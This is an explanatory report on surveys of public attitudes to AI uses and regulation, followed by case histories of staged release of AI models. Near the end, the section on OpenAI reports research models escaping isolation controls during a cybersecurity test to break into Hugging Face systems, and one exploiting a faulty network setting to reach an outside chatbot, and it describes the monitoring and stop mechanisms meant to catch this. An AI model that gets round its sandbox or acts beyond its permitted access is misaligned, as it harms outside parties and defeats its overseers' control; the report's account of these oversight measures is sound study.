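People on the left worried more about job losses for every use where the survey offered that option, but the size of this gap had little to do with how far apart the two sides' verdicts were. The largest gap in job worries was over robotic care assistants, which the two sides scored almost equally. Their verdicts diverged most on welfare decisions and facial recognition, where they also disagreed most about discrimination. Cancer scans did not fit this pattern, and eight uses are too few to prove it. People may also tick "discrimination" because they already dislike a use. Still, politics seems to affect verdicts mainly through views on fair treatment by public bodies and lenders, and much less through fear of unemployment.

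The survey also compared authoritarians, who favour order and obedience to authority, with libertarians, who put more weight on personal freedom. Authoritarians scored police facial recognition much higher (1.6 against 0.7) but driverless cars lower (−0.9 against −0.4). So people who support police use of AI can still be wary of driverless cars.

American studies differ on whether liberals or conservatives are more wary of AI. According to Sippy and colleagues, earlier US research found that conservatives tend to see AI as risky, although they oppose government oversight of it. In the survey by Mun and colleagues, however, strong liberals were less willing than moderates to use the systems (−0.34, or 17 fewer per hundred). The difference on whether the systems should be developed was smaller and not significant (−0.19). The −1.16 in the paper's text is again the figure weighted by confidence.

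The results may disagree because the questions differed. Someone can think AI in general is risky and still think an AI lawyer should be allowed, especially if they dislike restrictions on business. The American results are also too limited to show whether the British pattern, in which politics matters most for policing and welfare, holds in the United States.

Politics and demographic traits together explain only a small part of the variation in people's views, so most disagreement is between people who are similar on these measures. In Sippy and colleagues' models, they accounted for 16% of the variance in net scores for facial recognition, 9% for welfare decisions and 1% for mental health chatbots.

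### Differences between countries

Asian publics are generally more positive about AI than Western ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which combines several large surveys, describes people in Southeast Asia as consistently the most optimistic and people in North America and Europe as more sceptical. The Malay Mail (2026) reported Ipsos polling in which 70% of Malaysians said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, a smaller share than in China. Malaysians were also more likely to say that AI had saved them time at work in the past year (82%, compared with 62% across all the countries surveyed). As with individuals, it is unclear from these answers whether the experience or the optimism came first.

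Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. The New Zealand edition, *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), adds that people under 35 are the most likely to feel either, with 56% excited and 52% nervous on average across the 32 countries. Nervousness is therefore a poor measure of opposition, since the most nervous age group is also the most excited.

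Ipsos also reports that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. In Britain, concern about specific uses rose between late 2022 and late 2024, for example from 44% to 59% for welfare decisions. This rise may largely be the same shift, because the first British survey took place in November 2022.

### Beliefs about AI's risks and support for military uses

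*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested whether people's answers to general questions about AI predict what they think of particular military uses, which would make the general questions more useful to governments. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes on satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

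Participants also rated four statements about AI's benefits to society and four about its risks. The risks were mass unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters, and threats to humanity's existence. Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people who saw greater risks would support military AI less.

Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with slightly more support (0.10 points, averaged over the six uses) when other views were held fixed. The association was much stronger for perceived benefits (0.45 points) and somewhat stronger for belief in the usefulness of military force (0.17 points).

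Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may consider AI dangerous and conclude that their country needs it. Others may regard AI as powerful and so rate both its risks and its military usefulness highly. A tendency to agree with survey statements could raise all these ratings together. That tendency would also explain why greater confidence in international rules was associated with more support, again by 0.10, although the researchers had predicted less.

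Whichever explanation is right, general worry about AI's social effects didn't lead people to oppose these uses. This is consistent with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that people reject uses they consider risky, because that finding was about the risk of the particular use. Someone who expects AI to cause unemployment has no special reason to object to a system that analyzes satellite images.

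Objections on principle were similarly narrow. Agreeing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control had almost no relation to average support across the six uses (−0.01), but it was associated with clearly lower support for the one system that kills without human intervention. That system was also the least popular use in every country, though its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The middle of the scale is 4, not 3.5 as the paper states.

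Only about 5% of the variance in support lay between countries, even though these included China, the United States and a NATO member that borders Russia. Participants within any one country differed far more than the national averages did, so ranking countries by optimism does little to predict what a particular citizen will accept.

### Exposure to harm, values and familiarity

A group may object to a use because its members expect to be harmed, because they judge the same harm more severely, or because they know the technology less well. All three are plausible for women, who may have jobs more exposed to AI, report more compassion and concern for equality on average in research cited by Stephany and Duszynski, and use generative AI less. Mun and colleagues analysed personal traits and AI experience in separate models, so the gender gap they found includes any effect of men's greater use.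 That effect is probably modest, since even if men scored a full step higher on the scale of use, it would account for only 0.14 of the 0.48 difference over labour-replacement uses.

Exposure is the hardest of the three to study because surveys seldom measure it. The British researchers knew respondents' ethnicity, but the report has no data on whether the police had ever stopped them or a welfare office had wrongly refused them money. They did ask about harmful online content that AI may have produced, such as deepfakes and scams. Men reported encountering more of it than women did, yet men were more positive about AI. Concern can lower reported exposure. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that women may see less of this content because they limit what they do online to avoid it.

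Graduates' scepticism about AI may owe more to their political views than to their knowledge, though the evidence is only a hint. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's analysis, graduates were less likely than others to think that the benefits of most uses outweigh the concerns, and the report suggests this may be because they know more about the risks. Sippy and colleagues adjusted for political views and found that graduates were significantly more negative only about facial recognition. However, the two models also differ in other ways, which could explain the different results.

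Familiarity doesn't have a consistent effect either. People who had already heard of a use were more positive about it in six of the eight British cases, but driverless cars caused the most concern even though 93% had heard of them. Only 18% had heard of AI in welfare decisions, so most of the 59% who were concerned about this use probably first learned of it from the survey's description. Their views could change once they or people they know have dealt with such a system.

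An experiment could separate these explanations better than another poll. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that independent tests had found a facial recognition system equally accurate for every ethnic group, and tell the other half nothing about its accuracy. If the gap between Black respondents and the rest of the public closed among those told about the tests, unequal error would be the main objection. If the gap stayed open, the objection would more likely be to how the police use such systems, or to the police having them at all.

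## Polls and choice experiments on which guardrails people want

People who disagree about particular uses of AI agree much more about whether governments should limit AI. The British left and right were far apart on AI in welfare decisions, but in the United States, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). American pollsters have found large majorities for almost every safety rule they have asked about. Most of their questions don't mention the rule's downsides, so the answers are better evidence of which way people lean than of how much they would give up. The largest choice experiment on the subject found the same leanings, but considerably weaker ones.

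### What American pollsters asked in 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce.

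The AP-NORC poll offered only three answers, so people without an opinion may have picked one anyway, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the share who said "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included "not sure" as an answer. Although 16% chose it, 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly. Only 21% said the pace was right or too slow, compared with 35% in the AP-NORC poll, so most people who chose "not sure" would probably have picked one of those two answers otherwise. The surveys were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough.

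An answer of "too fast" also leaves open what anybody should do about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered people a choice of four courses for AI companies. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until it was possible to evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The two polls are compatible, though 30% is a large minority in favour of even a temporary halt.

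Support for specific safety rules is higher still. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted companies to disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, 89% wanted independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

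Another guardrail, a legal right to deal with a real person, comes closer to addressing the social concerns people raised about AI teachers and carers. More than 73% of 2,122 adults surveyed by Johns Hopkins University researchers wanted this right in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). People who view AI most positively wanted it too. It would let a parent who objects to an AI teacher ask for a human one. It would do less for teachers, because a school would only need to keep enough of them for the families who asked.

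The polls are vaguer about jobs. People told AP-NORC that protecting workers was important, but protection could mean retraining, a tax on automation or a ban on replacing staff, and someone can support the aim while opposing all three. The measures that Verasight and Quinnipiac described would mainly reduce accidents and misuse, and would not stop an employer from replacing its whole staff with an AI that had passed every test.

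### Questions that name no cost

Most adults in the AP-NORC poll also gave high importance to growing the economy and limiting environmental harm, and about half did so for promoting innovation. Respondents could call all of these goals extremely important because the question mentioned no trade-offs. A government that delays a new system for a year of tests, however, has to put one goal ahead of another.

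A question about a single rule has the same weakness. For example, independent review of powerful models could delay a useful medical tool, raise prices or favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Some people will think of these drawbacks unprompted, but others will support review assuming it has none. Such polls therefore tend to overstate how firmly people want a rule, probably by more for some rules than for others.

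Several pollsters have mentioned a downside of caution in the question, and majorities still chose caution. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to take their time and get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted AI quickly, even if that meant mistakes. In Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

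So people overlooking the drawbacks doesn't fully explain the majority. But the drawback in these questions is nearly always delay, which the 64% who think AI is developing too fast would hardly see as a drawback. They may even find safety standards more attractive after hearing that the standards would slow AI down. The Axios wording also implies that slow companies get AI right the first time, which no rule can guarantee. A harder test would mention something respondents might personally lose, such as a cheaper service or earlier access to a treatment.

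Gallup also found that Americans prefer to keep rules for safety and security even if AI development slows. Among those who took this view, 30% trusted AI somewhat or fully, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop it as quickly as possible. People who would do without the rules may expect less harm, so they aren't necessarily more willing to tolerate it.

### How the alternatives on offer change the result

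The size of a majority also depends on what else people can choose. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, shows this by pairing similar policies with different alternatives. The remaining voters in each row chose neither option.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
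| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Local data centre with guardrails | Local data centre without them | 73% | 6% |
| Local data centre with guardrails | No local data centre | 47% | 38% |

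A poll that offered voters only a ban or no rules could report 63% support for a ban, but support is 21% when mandatory standards are also an option. Many people who choose the ban in the first case probably want some kind of action, and a ban is the only one offered.

The descriptions of the options matter too. The mandatory standards were meant to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, whereas the option of no regulation placed all responsibility on users. Few people would accept responsibility for a bioweapon that someone else's AI designed, so the 78% to 8% result is weak evidence of how people view milder forms of deregulation.

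Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute reasonably takes this as a sign that most people support oversight however the question is worded, but the 19-point range also means that no single percentage is the true level of support. The institute's highest figures, including 86% for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, come from agree-or-disagree statements. These figures are the most likely to be too high, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

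82% agreed with one of those statements, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled. That is consistent with the 21% who preferred a ban to standards. It suggests that many people would allow development if the developer proves something first, which is also the idea behind staged release.

Americans are less sure whom they trust to set such conditions. In the Verasight survey, 43% said that industry-drafted rules are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they mainly protect the public. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but a May survey by CBS News (2026) found that most also doubt government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately.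 When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither, the most common answer.

### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three for the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

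- Objective: to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation in AI.
- Authority: government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- Level: the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Before each set of three pairs, they read a short text that gave equal space to the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

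People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but each of these effects was about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety over innovation, because the average includes pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. There were eight possible proposals, and the researchers never paired a proposal with an identical one, so the two proposals shared an aim in three-sevenths of pairs. The aim could not affect the choice in those pairs, so the gap in the other four-sevenths must have been about 12 × 7/4, or 21 points. This means that people choosing between the two aims chose safety roughly 60% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose governments over firms by about 53% to 47%.

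A 60–40 split is a clear preference, but it is much narrower than the eight-to-two majority in the Fox News poll. Part of the difference comes from the format, since the other two features also influenced people's choices. Careless answers would also move the result towards 50–50, but excluding the 39% of participants who failed a demanding attention check made the preferences only slightly stronger. Participants picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, which also suggests that many found the choice close or hurried through it. The random design keeps this habit from biasing the results.

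Like most of the polls, the experiment mentioned no drawbacks to any proposal, such as delays or higher prices from a safety measure. The innovation proposals were also forms of regulation, so choosing one wasn't a vote for fewer rules. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the middle of the scale. The 12 points therefore measure which of two attractive aims people put first, not how much innovation they would give up for safety.

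### Differences between the seven countries

The table gives each country's average agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 to 7, and which features its participants preferred.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Objective | Authority | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, not significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
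| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

Chinese participants agreed most that AI requires regulation, but they didn't clearly prefer safety to innovation. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Wanting regulation is evidently different from wanting to put safety first, so a poll about regulation alone would make China look like the most cautious of the seven countries.

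India's preference for safety also falls just short of significance in the paper's supplement, although the main text treats China as the only exception. Both countries' preferences become significant when the researchers remove the weights that match the sample to the population. In India, these weights make some participants, mostly people with little education, count as much as up to 17 average participants, so a few answers can move the estimate a lot. It is safer to conclude that the preference for safety is weak in China and India than that it is absent. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there may give economic growth a higher priority.

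Brazilians slightly prefer self-regulation in the workplace but not in policing or warfare, and South Africans show the same pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people favour private rules where states are less equipped to govern a complex technology, and also that people see the workplace as the natural business of firms. The first explanation may play a part, but the second fits better, because people who simply doubted the state's competence should also have preferred firms in policing and warfare.

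Across all seven countries, participants had no clear preference for governments or firms to regulate workplace AI. This is a little surprising, given that eight in ten Americans want their government to protect workers. Participants may have been thinking more about tools that schedule shifts or monitor staff, which a company could regulate itself, than about companies replacing their staff altogether.

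The overall preference for government is also less stable than the preference for safety. It was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of proposals people saw than in the first. Since the average over all three sets is only about three points, it must have been close to zero in the first set. The preference for safety didn't depend on the order of the sets.

American opinion on international rules looks much the same in an ordinary poll. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that voters split 51% to 49% on international coordination, but every party group put the public interest ahead of innovation.

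Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments are out of step with their citizens. They liken current American policy to the least popular combination of innovation, private authority and national rules, and the EU's AI Act to the most popular one. If the effects of these three features are additive, as their tests suggest, the least popular design would win about 41% of its pairings and the most popular about 59%. People clearly prefer the most popular design, but they don't reject the least popular one outright.

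### Perceived risk and the preference for safety

Before the experiment, participants said whether they saw AI as an opportunity or a risk to society. Those who saw it as a risk had a much stronger preference for safety. The preference was also stronger among people who found AI's consequences unpredictable and among those who expected AI to affect them badly. Perceived risk mattered mostly for the aim people chose, and less for who they thought should make the rules or at what level.

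These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so they may not be the cause. A generally cautious person could see more risk in AI and also choose safety whenever a survey offers it. But people described their view of AI before they saw any proposal, which rules out one problem in the studies that rated many uses at once.

In the nine-country survey on military AI, people who saw greater risks for society were, if anything, slightly more supportive of military uses. The two results together suggest that general worry about AI is a poor guide to which uses a person will oppose but a better guide to what they want regulation to achieve.

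Left-right ideology made little difference, but social position did. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. In the first group, the effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points smaller (a large difference, since the average effect is 12) and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, officials and executives who go by the opinions of people like themselves will underestimate how much the rest of the public cares about safety.

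### Limits on what AI systems produce

The conjoint proposals were very general, and "safety against AI harms" could cover anything from a faulty drone to a lost job. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who also worked on the military survey, asked more specifically how developers should adjust the output of AI systems. They questioned 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about four possible aims for those adjustments.

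The first is accuracy and reliability, so that a chatbot doesn't invent historical events or make false claims about people. The second is safety, for example withholding instructions for weapons or protecting private information. The third is correcting bias where a system's training data give a distorted picture of the world. The fourth is promoting what the researchers call aspirational imaginaries, which means showing the world as it should be even where the data are accurate.

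The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose that 30% of a country's surgeons are women, but an image generator shows women in only 10% of its images of surgeons. Raising that share to 30% corrects a bias, while raising it to 50% promotes an ideal, because it departs from the facts to encourage a more equal future.

In both Germany and the United States, accuracy and safety had the strongest support. Support was weaker for correcting bias and promoting ideals, particularly in Germany. Americans supported all four aims more than Germans did, and they also used AI more. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people in a country with more exposure to AI form firmer and more uniform expectations of it. With only two countries, other differences between them could explain the gap just as well. Views on free speech and experience of AI predicted people's answers better in Germany, while political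 ideology mattered more for support for promoting ideals in the United States.

The aims probably fall in this order because the first two require less agreement about values. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not invent facts, but people who want a fair picture of society can disagree about what is fair and whether a company should decide. The phrase "AI guardrails" covers all four aims, so the 91% who favoured guardrails in Quinnipiac's poll may include many people who would oppose some of these aims. The questions also leave out a drawback of guardrails, which is that a filter that blocks weapon instructions will sometimes block a chemistry student's questions, and users may react badly to such refusals.

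### Whether safeguards change the verdict on a use

People can want guardrails on AI in general and still reject a particular use, however well guarded it is. Questions that present the same use with and without a safeguard are therefore more informative. The safeguard pollsters ask about most is human supervision of the AI.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. For hiring, 34% accepted AI that only assists, so keeping a person in charge raised acceptance by about 25 percentage points but left it far below half. Friis and Riley found majority support for AI assistance in nearly all occupations, but they asked about AI that helps someone do a job. The Rutgers question puts respondents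 in the position of an applicant whom the AI is helping to judge.

People seem to want human supervision of AI for reasons beyond the mistakes they expect it to make. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 81% wanted AI and a person to read medical scans together even if AI were proven more accurate. Some may have thought the two together would be more accurate still. Others may want someone who can explain the result or take responsibility for it, which greater accuracy would not provide.

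The AI Policy Institute found a larger effect when it asked about data centres. 57% of voters chose a ban when the alternative was a local data centre with no rules specific to AI. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards, a net loss of a third of its supporters, although the wording of the ban was the same. The safeguards covered worker protections, safety, security and transparency, so it isn't clear which of them made the difference. They didn't cover noise, water or electricity prices, which may be what some of the remaining 38% object to. The institute reports both results for its full sample, so the same people probably answered both questions and could see what had changed.

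Randomly assigning people to one version or the other would avoid that problem. The experiment Chan and Kurtis registered does this for human oversight. Such a test is more useful than another poll on whether guardrails are important, because it can identify the uses for which a safeguard makes no difference.

Some people seem to want both safeguards and a prohibition. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI systems that could feel and perceive the world from their own point of view. Each person rated a random seven of fourteen statements about the governance, risks or benefits of such systems. Among the public, 85% agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, and 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system. Because these shares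 add up to 126%, at least about a quarter of the public must hold both views. They may want safeguards in case somebody builds such a system by accident or in defiance of a ban, rather than as a condition for building one.

AI researchers were less cautious, with 68% in favour of safeguards now and 17% against ever building such systems. But neither group's answers apply easily to an AI teacher or benefits interviewer. Few people have given much thought to machines that feel, and the statement about safeguards didn't specify the risks or who would face them, so some respondents may have wanted to protect people and others to protect the AI.

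## Case histories of staged release

Most American voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted companies to show that they could control a smarter-than-human AI before building it. Staged release sets a similar condition for widening access. AI companies have used it since 2019, and Utah is now using it for an AI that prescribes acne treatments. These cases show that staged release can catch frequent errors and some misuse, but is poorly suited to finding the job losses and dependence that many people worry about.

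### How staged release works

A staged release has five parts:

1. **Limited access.** The developer starts with a few users, a weaker version or a low-risk task.
2. **Observation.** Somebody records what goes wrong and how people use the system.
3. **A test for moving on.** The results have to meet a standard, ideally one fixed in advance.
4. **Wider access.** More people get the system, or it does more with less supervision.
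5. **The power to stop.** The developer or a regulator can halt the process or return to an earlier stage.

A release may have only some of these parts. For example, if nobody sets a standard in advance, a developer under pressure can convince itself to accept almost any result. A developer that publishes open weights can no longer stop the release.

### The range from fully closed to fully open

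In her 2023 framework, Solaiman lists staged release as one of six levels of access. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control.

| Level | Control the developer keeps | Scrutiny outsiders can give | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Complete | Almost none; they may not know the system exists | Google's Imagen |
| Staged | Shrinks with each step | Grows with each step | GPT-2 |
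| Hosted on the developer's servers | Can block users and change the system | Mostly trying inputs and looking at outputs | Midjourney |
| Through a programming interface (API) | Can track users and cap their activity | More systematic testing, sometimes further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Very little after the download | Close study of the model, but not always of its training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
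| Fully open | Practically none | Study of every component | BLOOM |

Staged release is a schedule, unlike the other five, which are types of access. A developer can move in stages from closed to hosted and stop there, or continue to a full download, and the last step matters more for safety than the number of steps.

Developers can also restrict who has access at most of these levels. Solaiman considers these restrictions unreliable for downloadable models, since an approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague, but she thinks they still present some barrier. She also warns that they leave important decisions to a few rich companies. Outsiders who might notice that a system works badly for their community have to ask the developer for permission to examine it.

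### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It trained the model in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and released them over nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Size released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Larger models generally write better, so the company planned to learn from each size before releasing the next. It also gave four outside organisations early access or made research agreements with them.

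OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical understanding, but no sign that they had built anything. The discussion had declined by mid-May. This was decent evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who don't plan on public forums, as the report acknowledges. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and found that it could produce text consistent with an ideology.

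In May, OpenAI published a simple detector that could distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, when guessing would score 50%. By November, the company had a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model. Half the texts in the test came from GPT-2, and the detector is less useful where machine-written text is rarer. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector correctly classifies about 95% of both kinds. It will catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags will be human-written.

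Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people news stories that GPT-2 had generated from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the two largest models, which was statistically similar to the rating for genuine articles. A follow-up without hand-picking also found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million models. So once the 774-million model came out in August, withholding the largest one was probably preventing little extra deception.

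The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in GPT-2's outputs, and OpenAI also explored the subject and published examples. OpenAI's main stated reasons for going ahead were minimal evidence of misuse, the benefits it had seen, and what it had learned from partners and other researchers, and did not include bias. These reasons describe what had reassured the company, rather than a standard set in February that the models could have failed.

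Some critics called the delay a publicity stunt that made an ordinary research model sound dangerous, and others complained that it kept independent researchers from studying the model. The report gives some support to the first charge, since it attributes the forum discussions of misuse to media attention after the announcement. But publicity alone wouldn't have required nine months of monitoring and long negotiations with partners, and the company could have wanted both attention and caution.

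The second charge is stronger, because researchers outside the partnerships had the smaller models and a set of sample outputs, but not the model that worried OpenAI most. The team that built GROVER, a fake-news generator, argued that releasing large generators helps people defend against them, because the best detector it found for GROVER's text was GROVER itself. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, since its most accurate detector used a different kind of model from the generator.

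OpenAI also could not keep the technology behind GPT-2 to itself. Students at Brown University published a similar model before the staged release ended, partly to show that it was possible. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce its results.

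### Stable Diffusion in 2022

Stability AI planned a shorter sequence for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with a hosted version first and open weights later. According to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days after hosted access began. She estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

Since Stability AI intended to publish the weights anyway, the leak mainly deprived it of time to observe and the option of changing its mind. If testers had found on day 20 that people were using the model to make sexual images of their classmates, the company could have changed its own service, but not the copies on other people's computers.

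OpenAI released each size of GPT-2 for download, so it couldn't recall any of them. Stopping the staged release after August would not have withdrawn the 774-million-parameter model from people who had already downloaded it. A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do all the testing that matters before releasing it, when few people have used the system and the least is known about it.

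### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview by user instead of by model size, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. The model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In internal testing, it found previously unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old, in every major operating system and web browser, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Testing a smaller model first helps less when abilities rise this suddenly.

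In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic says it decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says access went instead to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

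This stage was meant both to observe the model and to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had an equally capable AI. If they make the repairs in time, the system does less harm when it spreads. The approach works only until someone else builds or steals such a system, and only for software whose maintainers can keep up with the repairs.

The restricted release of Mythos Preview also involved the concentration of power that Solaiman warned about, because one company chose who received a powerful tool, and several of the recipients were among the world's largest companies. Vetted partners are unlikely to misuse a model, so the restricted stage could reveal the model's capabilities but very little about what the public would try to do with it.

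Anthropic planned to use its findings to decide how to release later models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company then released Claude Mythos 5 initially to selected partners and gave the public Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards.

### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and public release

OpenAI now applies stages before a model reaches any customer. The change followed an incident in July 2026, when its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model never meant for release. A developer that restricts access only by limiting the number of users will miss this kind of harm, because the model can act by itself.

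In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model can move to the next stage. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives a detailed account.

- **Research:** The company trains models without internet access and monitors all their reasoning.
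- **Internal deployment:** Staff use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. It first has to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended and whether people can monitor it.
- **External deployment:** The public gets access after further tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models. OpenAI then looks for users who attempt cyberattacks, seek help with biological weapons or copy the model illicitly, and for misbehaviour by the model itself.

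OpenAI has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people take to decide. On 20 September, a research model exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

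OpenAI conducts most of these reviews itself. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August. It has also begun to let outside assessors examine models that the public can't download. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will do this work on site. This eases Solaiman's trade-off between control and scrutiny, although OpenAI still decides whom to invite.

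### Pressure from rivals

A company that waits for test results gives its competitors time to catch up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports OpenAI's view that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. The company wants all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also calls on governments to change the incentives.

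OpenAI has an interest in rules that also slow its rivals, but the reasoning is sound. GPT-2 is an early example. Once outsiders could build a similar model, a longer delay at OpenAI would have protected the public less and less.

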